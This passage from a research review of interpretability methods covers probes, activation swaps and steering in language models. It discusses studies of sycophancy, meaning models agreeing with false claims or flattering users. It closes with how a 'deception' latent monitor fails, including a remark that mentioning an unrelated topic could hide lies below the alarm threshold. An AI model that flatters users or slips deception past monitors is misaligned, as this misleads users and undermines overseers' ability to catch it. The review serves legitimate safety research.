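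In another experiment, the researchers trained the geometry directly, with no loss for wrong predictions. For each variable (rule, response and payment), they computed the difference in activations between its two values for each combination of the other two variables. The loss decreased as these differences became more nearly parallel. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first word that required inference rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Applying the loss only to the lower layers raised accuracy by about 0.05, which was not significant, compared with 0.17 for the middle layers and 0.21 for the higher ones.

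This is the most direct evidence so far that a shared axis helps a language model generalise. However, to compute the loss, the researchers had to label each trial with the rule in force and the correct response, which a model normally has to infer. The training may therefore have helped by teaching the models to keep track of the rule at all, rather than by making the directions parallel. A useful control would use the same labels to make the rule easy to decode without making the directions parallel.

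### Grammatical number learned from pictures

In the monkey experiment, the held-out conditions were excluded only from the decoder's training. The animals had seen all of them many times, as Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger test would present the network itself with something new and check whether it applies what it has already learned.

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested this with grammatical number, the difference between "dog" and "dogs". A language model could handle number by storing which verbs each noun occurs with, without any general representation of singular and plural. To rule this out, they taught a pair of new nouns to the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, which accept both images and text. Only the pictures showed whether each noun was singular or plural.

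1. They added two new words to the vocabulary, here written [wug] and [wugs]. Each was a single token with a vector of its own, so the model could not see the final "s".
2. They showed the model pictures of one imaginary creature with captions such as "Look at the [wug]", and pictures of two with "Look at the [wugs]". The captions were otherwise identical. Training changed only the vectors for the new words.
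3. They tested the words in sentences without pictures, comparing the probability of the correct verb with that of the wrong one, as in "The tiny [wugs] jump" and "The tiny [wugs] jumps". Up to three other nouns of the opposite number could come between the subject and the verb.

The smaller model ranked the correct verb higher 74.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This fell to 67.4% with pictures of a different creature and 69.5% with plain pink blobs. Both models did better with real nouns, and accuracy dropped with more intervening nouns. During training, the vectors for the new words also moved in the expected directions, [wug] towards real singular nouns and [wugs] towards real plural ones.

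Before adding the new nouns, Studdiford and Misra used real nouns to find interventions that changed the model's choice of verb, such as swapping its activity along one learned direction. The same interventions generally worked on sentences with the new nouns. Their effects did not differ significantly between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from informative text, though this doesn't prove that the effects are equal.

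These results fit a shared representation of number that the models can apply to new words, whether the evidence comes from a picture or a sentence. They are hard to explain with a list of nouns and their verbs, since the new nouns had never occurred with an informative verb. The transfer is imperfect and may depend on the design of these models. Both models use the same vector to read a word and to predict it, so learning to predict [wugs] for a picture of two creatures also changes how the model reads the word in a sentence. The researchers leave models with separate vectors to future work.

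### Why transfer can fail

A transfer score near 0.5 suggests that the axes are separate, but a score well below 0.5 is as informative as one equally far above it. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports a decoder that distinguished left from right for a person's own position on a screen. The decoder scored 0.73 on the position of prey the person had chosen and 0.32 on the position of prey they had not chosen. The score of 0.32 means that the brain uses much the same axis for the unchosen prey, but in the opposite direction.

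In language models, a probe for whether a statement is correct can fail badly on a new dataset. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on the TruthfulQA question set scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another set, HaluEval, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the first probe's. Without the second probe, a researcher might have concluded that the model had no information about correctness on HaluEval.

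But a network can have a shared representation even when probes trained on different contexts find different directions. Suppose closing a bridge adds 1 along a shared axis and 2 along an axis used only for bridges. A decoder trained on bridges will rely mostly on the bridge axis, so it may fail on tunnels even though the shared axis is there. Training the decoder on several contexts favors the shared axis. In *The Confidence Manifold*, adding training datasets improved Qwen2-7B's transfer scores on two other question sets by 31 and 28 percentage points.

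Different directions can also depend on the same model components. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used probes to predict when misleading cues in physics problems would affect a model's answers. Probes for two types of cue had a cosine similarity of only 0.018, and each performed near chance on the other type. Yet interventions suggested that both types involved the same attention heads, which move information between tokens.

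### Why transfer can succeed without an abstraction

A decoder can transfer by using a surface cue present in every context, as in the earlier example of the word "lie". *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between lies about geography, science and history, but acknowledges that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the answers.

Researchers can check for such a cue by testing how well a classifier does with the cue alone. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) did this for a probe that detects pairs of passages that mirror each other rhetorically. The probe scored 0.93, but a classifier given only the distance between the passages in the text scored 0.98, so the probe's score is not good evidence that the model represents this relation.

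*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) trained probes to detect impressive-sounding but flawed methods in analysts' claims. The probes transferred between subject areas whose descriptions of these methods shared at most 17% of their words, and the paper concludes that they rely on an abstract representation. The low overlap makes shared vocabulary an unlikely explanation for the transfer, but the probes could still be relying on similarities in tone or sentence structure. The lowest transfer score was also only 0.58.

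Chance can be well above 0.5. *Confidence Without Cause* tested a probe on areas of physics that it had not been trained on and found a score of 0.750, only slightly above the average of 0.734 for randomly shuffled labels. Combining contexts can also inflate a score. In another test in the same paper, the score was 0.82 for two types of cue together, but only 0.67 and 0.69 for the types separately. The probe's outputs were higher for the type whose correct answer was usually "yes", so part of its apparent success came from recognising the type.

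Even when a decoder transfers for the right reason, the network may not use the information it reads. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained a probe to read the direction of cause and effect from a model's activations on questions about real things. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.91 on questions about invented things with nonsense names, so it probably wasn't relying on particular words. But the model's own yes-or-no answers scored more than 0.40 lower than the probe. The model may use this information for something other than answering yes or no, but only an intervention could show that.

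## Causal tests of common use

When a probe transfers from bridges to tunnels, both contexts encode the property in a similar format, but later layers may use it differently or not at all. Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether and how they use it. The simplest way is ablation, but ablating a unit gives the same result whether the unit encodes a shared abstraction or two unrelated features.

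### What ablation misses

Suppose a network processes text about bridges and tunnels that are open, down to one lane, or closed. A single unit encodes this status for both bridges and tunnels, and other units encode which of the two the text is about. The table gives the status unit's value in two possible networks.

| Status | Bridge, in either network | Tunnel, network with one code | Tunnel, network with separate codes |
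|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One lane | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closed | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both networks describe every crossing correctly. The network with one code has a shared abstraction, the status of a crossing. The other has two features in one unit, and the context determines how its later layers use that unit's value.

Ablation sets the unit to 0. The network with one code then describes every crossing as open, while the other describes every bridge as open and every tunnel as closed. In both networks, accuracy falls from 100% to 33% on bridges and on tunnels if the three statuses are equally common. Ablation shows that the output depends on the unit in each context, but not whether a value of the unit means the same thing in both. For the same reason, the ablations of word-sense neurons described earlier couldn't show what those neurons represent.

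A swap does distinguish the two networks. If we take the value 2 from a passage about a closed bridge and insert it into a passage about an open tunnel, the network with one code describes the tunnel as closed, while the network with separate codes describes it as down to one lane.

Let e_A(s) be the unit's value for status s in context A, and let F(u, c) be the output when the unit has value u and the rest of the activations are c. If the unit's value from context A replaces its value in context B, the output is F(e_A(s), c_B), where c_B is the rest of the activations in context B. Without the swap, the output is F(e_B(s), c_B). The two outputs are equal for every s only if the later layers respond to e_A(s) and e_B(s) in the same way.

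Separate codes can also agree by accident. If two contexts each assign the same k values to k statuses at random, one value per status, they match completely with probability 1/k!, which is 1/2 for two statuses, 1/6 for three and 1/5,040 for seven. A successful swap is therefore weak evidence of sharing for a yes-or-no property and much stronger evidence for a property with many possible values, such as the day of the week.

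The change also has to fit the new context. If the altered passage about a tunnel continues with a closed bridge, the swap has moved more than the status. The four explanations of a shared response therefore make different predictions:

| Explanation | Ablating the unit | Inserting a value from A into B | Where the swap should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared abstraction | Harms both A and B | A matching change, in terms that fit B | Only where the property doesn't apply |
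| Incidental sharing | Harms both A and B | No consistent change, or one that matches only by chance | For most values |
| Surface sharing | Harms whatever depends on the shallow property | Carries over a word or its spelling, whatever B is about | Where A and B share a meaning but no wording |
| Associative sharing | Harms both, as far as both rely on the unit | Moves B towards whatever usually accompanies A | Where the two things occur apart |

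### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known swaps of this kind on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used a 30-million-latent cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents learn to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers. For a given prompt, they traced which latents influenced which others, grouped latents with related meanings, and then changed these groups in the original model.

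In a simple case, the model completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the latents for Texas and activated the ones for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento" rather than "California", so the inserted latents supplied the state and the rest of the network still computed its capital.

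In the multilingual case, the prompt asks for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. It has three parts that can vary separately, and the researchers replaced them one at a time.

| Part | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Latents for antonyms by latents for synonyms | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Latents for the size sense of "small" by latents for the heat sense of "hot" | An antonym of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
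| Language | Latents that detect one language by those that detect another | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

The latents for synonyms and for "hot" came from English prompts, but they had the corresponding effect in French and Chinese. Shared words or letters can't explain the effect in Chinese, because the Chinese prompt has none in common with the English one. If the latents had represented only English words, the model would have completed the Chinese prompt in English.

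However, the operation swap required a strong intervention. Lindsey and colleagues inserted the synonym latents at six times their activation in the synonym prompt, and the swap only began to work at about four times. They call this strength unnatural. One possible reason is that the transcoder captures only part of how the model represents "antonym", so the inserted latents have to outweigh the rest. The threshold was similar in all three languages, though, which is some evidence that the English latents fitted the French and Chinese computations about as well as the English one. In the capitals experiment, the replacements that needed a stronger intervention were places other than US states, which suggests they fitted the computation less naturally.

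The sharing is also incomplete. Of the 27 latents in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagram for every language. The latents for "large" had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its French and Chinese counterparts. These examples were selected from the method's successes, and it gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

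To test how general the pattern is, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compares paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each pair, it divides the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in either. Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs did, with the largest difference in the middle layers and little in the first and last. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was especially clear for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, which don't share a writing system. The comparison measures only which latents are active, so it suggests that larger models share more of them across languages but doesn't test whether the models use the shared latents in the same way.

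A sceptic might say that the model just translates everything into English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text. They scored each latent by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

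H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Here pₗ is the share of the latent's active passages in language l. A latent active in only one language scores 0, one split equally between two scores 0.43, and one spread equally over all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the mixture. A model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and no English, had the same pattern. So the shared middle layers don't depend on English, although a model trained mostly on English may still favour it.

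Even activation across languages is weaker evidence of a shared abstraction than a swap, because a latent for commas would also activate evenly. Harrasse and colleagues also intervened on a small set of latents in the final layers that carry the language. Suppressing those for one language and activating those for another changed the language of the output, consistent with the language swap in Claude. Another of their examples is less convincing because spelling could explain it. In one model, some latents linked the Arabic word "qalb" (heart) with an older sense, "change", which they describe as recovering a deep etymological relation, but both senses are written with the same consonants.

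### Addition without a plus sign

Arithmetic allows a stricter test because a digit has ten possible values. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each latent was active. On 36 + 59, some latents estimated the size of the result while others computed its last digit. One latent was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and it supported an answer ending in 5.

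The same latent was also active in texts that are not arithmetic exercises:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, a period started at minute 6. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted an end at minute 45.
- In a business table, costs rose by about $9,000 a month. The latent was active where the next cost, after $26,880, was $35,820. Presumably it contributed the 5 in 35 thousand, from 26 and 9.
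- In a citation, the latent was active before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995.

The rule "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9" covers all of these contexts, which counts against incidental sharing, though a list like this could come from it. The citation also counts against surface sharing, because 1959 isn't printed in it. The model has to supply that number from what it has learned about the journal.

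Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the latent in the citation with one for two numbers that both end in 9. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the last digit should become 8, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A random change to another digit would have given 8 only one time in nine. This is a single swap, but it closely matches what we would expect from a shared abstraction, including that the result was a year and not a bare sum.

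Two settings can make common use of a feature even when their final outputs differ. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the latents for 4 + 5 raise the probability of "9", as they would in a plain sum. They also feed a multiplication that leads to the correct answer, 27, and other latents that respond to the form of the expression promote this route. The intermediate value means the same thing in both settings, although "9" is the correct output only for the plain sum.

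### Agreement and praise

Interventions can also show that a category people treat as one thing contains several. Sycophancy means agreeing excessively with a user or flattering them. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) examined three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim (sycophantic agreement), agreeing with a true one (genuine agreement), and praising the user. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim.

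For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activation vector of examples without it from the average of examples with it. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of this difference, and measured how often each behaviour occurred. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points. They counted a layer as selective if steering there changed the target by at least 3 points and by at least three times as much as any other behaviour. (They treated changes of less than 1 point in the other behaviours as 1 point.)

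| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another | Share of layers that are selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
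| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 0.63 |

The evidence for separating praise from agreement is good. Sycophantic agreement started near 0%, so it had room to rise, but it barely moved in the Qwen models when the researchers increased praise. The direction for praise also had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the directions for both sorts of agreement in every layer. A monitor for flattery would therefore be poor at detecting agreement with false claims, and vice versa.

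The table's evidence for separating the two sorts of agreement is weaker than it looks. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers then steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. A single "agree with the user" direction would give the same result, because pushing it up could only add agreement with false claims, and pushing it down could only remove agreement with true ones.

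The geometry has a similar ambiguity. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that a general agreement signal splits into two. But suppose the network has one feature for agreeing, along a vector A, and another for the claim being true, along a vector T at right angles to A. An example contributes +A if the model agrees and −A if it disagrees, and +T or −T depending on whether the claim is true. If all four combinations are equally common, the direction for genuine agreement is proportional to A + T and the direction for sycophantic agreement to A − T. Their cosine similarity is

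(|A|² − |T|²) / (|A|² + |T|²)

The cosine similarity between A + T and A − T is 0.99 when T is 7% as long as A, and 0.07 when T is 93% as long. One agreement feature that never splits, combined with a truth feature that grows from layer to layer, would therefore fit these figures too. It would also fit the paper's finding that sycophantic agreement remains detectable in later layers after the direction for genuine agreement is removed, because A + T and A − T are almost at right angles in those layers.

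Tests on harder questions give some independent support for separating sycophantic from genuine agreement. On TruthfulQA questions, the unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, so steering could raise or lower this sycophantic agreement. Steering sycophantic agreement changed it 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours, compared with 2.9 times for genuine agreement. However, the unsteered model correctly agreed with true claims in only 6.2% of answers, so steering could not lower genuine agreement by much. In conversations where a user kept pressing a false assumption, steering along the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. The difference was much smaller for the number of times the model changed its position (0.14 against 0.10).

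A more direct test would add the two directions together and steer along the sum, using questions on which neither behaviour is near its limit. If there is a shared agreement feature, the sum is mostly A, so steering along it should change agreement with true and false claims by similar amounts.

### Five directions with one effect

The opposite mistake is to infer a common representation from a common effect. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to steer five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which acted as an agent that could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. For each trait, Yap trained a probe on SAE latents and passed the probe's weights through the SAE's decoder to get a steering vector. Yap tested 50 scenarios in each of 36 conditions.

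Without steering, the model mostly produced requests for help. All five vectors reduced these requests, including the deference vector, which should have increased them. The table gives two of these effects at the same steering setting, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Steering vector | Layer | Effect on autonomy | Effect on number of other tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
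| Tool-use eagerness | 21 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | 23 | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk calibration | 21 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 15 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Yap concludes that the model has one dominant "agency axis", a disposition to act or to ask. Yet the vectors were nearly at right angles, and their largest cosine similarity was 0.086. If the axis exists, it describes the model's behaviour rather than a single direction in its activations. Many different changes can affect the same decision. For example, one vector might make a task look easier and another might make the user look less helpful, and either would lead the model to ask fewer questions.

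Even the common effect comes partly from how the behaviours were measured. A run counted as autonomous if it contained no request for help and as deferential if it contained one, so the two scores always move in opposite directions. A model that does nothing also counts as autonomous, so the model would have had a perfect autonomy score when the autonomy vector was strong enough to stop all tool use. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on autonomy but no significant effect on other tool calls, and Yap describes both as merely suppressing behaviour.

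The cosine similarities are also hard to interpret, since most of the vectors belong to different layers. Only the vectors for tool use and risk calibration share a layer, and their cosine similarity was −0.065. Their probes predicted the two traits equally well, but only the tool-use vector increased another kind of activity. The remaining evidence for several representations is what the model did instead of asking: 48% of its tool calls ran code with the autonomy vector, and 88% were web searches with the tool-use vector at a higher strength.

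A swap would be more informative than these pushes, because the model's asking can only increase or decrease, and almost any disturbance could reduce it. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show how much of the effect is specific to the five traits.

### Activations the network never produces

Both steering and strong swaps can create activation vectors unlike any that occur naturally, and the network's response to them may reveal little about its ordinary computation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a swap at natural strength can create such vectors. Suppose a network's activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, even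 though both coordinates come from natural activations.

Grant and colleagues also found such shifts with three common methods in real models: adding an average difference, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping values along learned directions. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive, because the expected output may then come from a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. They mention experiments that multiply activations by up to 15, and the sixfold synonym swap in Claude raises the same concern.

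The specific outputs partly address this concern. An arbitrary disturbance could easily stop the model from answering "large", but it would be unlikely to produce a suitable synonym in both French and Chinese. This supports the claim that the model can use the inserted latents in every language, but doesn't establish that it uses them this way at ordinary strength. Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones when researchers learn the directions to swap. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the shift away from natural activations without making the swaps less accurate, but they regard it as a first step.

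### Directions that pass for the wrong reason

A swap can also succeed along a direction that the network doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a small example. A network turns a number x into h = (x, 0, x) and computes its output as 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so x reaches the output only through h₃. The table shows what happens when values from x = 5 replace those from x = 1.

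| Experiment | h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no change | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5, no change | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Swap along h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap works even though it does not change h₃. The ignored entry h₁ differs between the inputs, and the swap transfers part of that difference to h₂, an entry that can affect the output but ordinarily does not. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

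They looked for it in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier example, in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. They trained one direction in a layer of neurons and one in the residual stream to carry the order of the two names. Then they removed from each direction the part that has no effect on the next weight matrix's output, and repeated the swap. The table gives the share of answers that changed and the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name.

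| Direction | Preference removed | Answers changed | Preference removed, without the ignored part | Answers changed, without the ignored part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the neuron layer | 46.7% | 4.2% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| In the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the neuron layer loses most of its effect, while the one in the residual stream keeps most of it. Makelov and colleagues conclude that only the residual stream direction faithfully represents the order of the names, which agrees with earlier work on how GPT-2 does the task.

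Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check can reject good directions. They apply it to h₃ in the small network and find that the swap keeps only 20% of its effect. However, they don't rescale the remaining direction to length one. After rescaling, the swap has its full effect, but so does the swap along what remains of the illusory direction. With or without rescaling, the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network, because the output depends on only one direction in h. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the next weight matrix has 768 outputs.

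Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that changes 4% of answers is the result of a failed search, not an illusion. They note that a model which barely prefers the correct name could lose half of its preference without any practical change, but the unsteered model here favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of the log odds would reduce this to between 6 and 7 to 1. Their strongest point concerns a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction can produce the desired answer without representing anything general, so researchers should train on many examples and test on others.

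Testing on new examples does not entirely remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes directions that combine two properties the network keeps separate. Suppose one coordinate is 2 for "woman" and −2 for "man", and another is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. The network chooses "are" if the number coordinate is positive and "is" otherwise, and ignores gender. "The man" is then (−2, −1) and "the woman" is (2, −1). Replacing the component of "the man" along (1, 1)/√2 with that of "the woman" gives (0, 1), so the network continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The reverse swap gives (0, −3) and "is". These swaps would work for any singular nouns with the same values, and they wrongly suggest that the network follows a rule that women take plural verbs.

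The network ordinarily uses the number coordinate, unlike h₂ in the earlier example. In the toy case, swapping the coordinates separately reveals the problem. Swapping only the gender coordinate has no effect because the network ignores it, and swapping only the number coordinate has none because both subjects are singular. Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

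The danger is greatest when researchers train a direction to make the swap succeed. Lindsey and colleagues instead chose and labelled their groups of latents before measuring the effects of changing them, so the danger is smaller for their multilingual and addition results. Some danger remains because they favoured latents that the transcoder predicted would matter for the output.

### Maps that are too flexible

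Causal abstraction is the general framework behind these swaps. In it, a network implements an algorithm if changing parts of the network has the same effects as changing the corresponding variables of the algorithm. This correspondence needs a map from activations to variables, which researchers usually require to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted.

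A flexible enough map can do the task itself. If every input produces a different activation vector, the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable, and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map only has to find an activation vector that the network turns into the required output. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with randomly initialised language models, which cannot complete the sentences about Mary and John. With a flexible map, swaps in these models still produced the algorithm's predicted output 100% of the time.

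One reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that there is no known example of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks do. So the restriction may exclude few real cases. But researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which would miss nonlinear examples. Parasite features also show that linearity alone isn't enough. An untrained copy of the model is a useful control, because a swap that works equally well there isn't evidence of anything the model learned. The complexity of the map is informative too. Sutter and colleagues found that perfect matches needed less complex maps as training progressed, which suggests that training brings the network closer to the algorithm.

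### Separate directions with mixed effects

Two features may not be independent even if their directions don't overlap and their effects don't interact. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained SAEs on the activations of two models and found that most latents were informative about only one of these concepts. They then steered with the latent most correlated with each concept and used probes on the final layer to measure the effect on all four concepts.

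Steering with two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Individual latents often changed several concepts, which is compatible with this result. For example, if one latent raises the score for past tense by 2 and for positive sentiment by 1, and another raises them by 1 and 3, then without any interaction, steering with both raises the scores by 3 and 4, even though each latent affects both concepts.

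Mueller and colleagues measured selectivity as the change in the target concept divided by the total change in the others. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the SAE. At 0.25, the other concepts together changed four times as much as the target. The best single latents scored up to 1.29, so selective control was possible for some concepts.

Some of this spread may come from the method, which set each latent to five times its largest activation in the training data, well outside its natural range. The paper also mentions evidence that the latents that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output, so the most correlated latent could be the wrong one to steer. But both explanations support the paper's practical conclusion that researchers need to measure the effects on several concepts, even when latents respond cleanly and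 their directions don't overlap. This applies to the sycophancy study too. Its near-orthogonal directions for praise and agreement would not have shown that the behaviours are independent. The better evidence is that increasing one behaviour left the other almost unchanged when the other could still have changed.

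## What each reading implies for a monitor

Suppose the engineers monitoring the "deception" latent flag a transcript of the model's work whenever the latent exceeds a threshold. The transcripts the monitor misclassifies will depend on why the latent responds to the examples used to label it.

### Errors under each explanation

If the latent represents deception in general, the monitor should catch forms that nobody tested, such as a chart with a misleading axis. But the latent should also be active when the model writes a novel about a con artist or reads a phishing email to warn the user about it. The label is correct in these cases, but the model isn't deceiving anyone. A higher threshold may not help, because a vividly written villain could activate the latent more strongly than the model's own matter-of-fact lie about a test result.

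Incidental sharing causes false alarms on unrelated inputs. If the latent also responds to car repair, alarms will increase when a chain of garages starts using the model, even though it lies no more often than before. Incidental sharing can also hide bad behaviour if the two features partly cancel each other, as opposite features did in the toy models. A lie about brake pads might then stay below the threshold, and anyone who discovered this could hide other lies by mentioning brakes.

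When a feature has split into sibling latents, a monitor may watch only some of them. Engineers usually choose a latent by comparing deceptive examples with honest ones. If most of their deceptive examples are false reports of finished work, they will probably choose a latent for false reports and leave the one for forged documents unwatched. A good score for the dictionary doesn't rule out splitting, as Shi and colleagues point out. Watching all the siblings avoids this problem but adds up their false alarms. Five latents that are each active on a different 0.1% of harmless transcripts together flag 0.5%.

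Absorption makes a general latent miss specific instances, often familiar ones, because a concept usually needs to be common in the training text to get its own latent. A general "fraud" latent might respond to an obscure invoicing trick but not to a Ponzi scheme. Engineers who assume that famous frauds are easy to detect and test the monitor only on unusual ones would then overestimate how well it works.

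| Explanation | Typical false alarms | Typical misses | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared abstraction | Fiction, news and other harmless instances | Harm that doesn't involve the concept | Checking what the model is actually doing |
| Incidental sharing | An unrelated topic | Cases where the other feature lowers the reading | A second signal without the same overlap |
| Surface sharing | Honest text with the same vocabulary | Lies in ordinary words | Tests that vary wording and meaning separately |
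| Associative sharing | Disapproval or refusal of the act | Acts without their usual accompaniment | Tests where the two things occur apart |
| Splitting | Few, if only one narrow latent is watched | Cases that belong to sibling latents | Watching the siblings together |
| Absorption | Few additional ones | Familiar instances with their own latents | Reading the general direction from the whole reconstruction |

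### When bad transcripts are rare

The numbers in this example are invented. Out of a million transcripts, 100 are bad, and the monitor catches 90 of them. The latent also responds to car repair, which comes up in 0.5% of the other 999,900 transcripts and causes about 5,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

90 / (90 + 5,000) ≈ 1.8%

and reviewers have to read about 57 flagged transcripts to find each bad one.

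In general, let b be the share of transcripts that are bad, r the share of bad ones that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags. The share of correct alarms is

br / (br + (1 − b)f)

In a test set with 1,000 bad and 1,000 harmless transcripts, the same monitor would catch 900 bad ones and raise 5 false alarms, so 99.4% of its alarms would be right. Only b has changed, not the latent. For half of the alarms on the million transcripts to be right, engineers would have to reduce f from 0.5% to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless transcripts. Few test sets are large enough to measure such a low rate.

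A monitor can raise many false alarms even when its latent is labeled correctly. Suppose the latent responds only to deception, but 2% of about a million harmless transcripts contain deception in fiction, news or quoted emails. The monitor then raises about 20,000 false alarms, and fewer than 0.5% of its alarms are correct. A latent that represents a true abstraction can therefore make a worse monitor than one that also responds to an unrelated concept.

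Raising the threshold helps if the harmless car-repair transcripts activate the latent more weakly than the deceptive ones do. If a higher threshold still flags 60 of the deceptive transcripts but only 500 of the car-repair transcripts, the share of correct alarms rises to 11%. If car repair activates the latent more strongly than deception does, a higher threshold removes the deceptive transcripts first.

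### A second signal

Suppose a second signal catches 80% of the bad transcripts and flags 1% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first signal's, a monitor that requires both signals would flag 0.5% × 1% = 0.005% of the harmless transcripts, or about 50. The table compares ways of combining the signals.

| When the alarm sounds | Bad transcripts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
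|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Both signals, independent errors | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| Both signals, when the second also flags half of the first's false alarms | 72 | 2,500 | 2.8% |
| Either signal, independent errors | 98 | 14,950 | 0.7% |

Requiring both signals makes the alarms far more reliable but misses 18 more transcripts. Nearly all of the improvement depends on the two signals being independent. In the third row, the second signal might be a probe on the same activations that also responds to car repair. Accepting either signal works better for absorption because the second signal can catch transcripts the first misses, but it also adds false alarms.

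Two signals produced by different methods may still contain the same errors. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about the safety tests of an Anthropic model. The evaluators were largely models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

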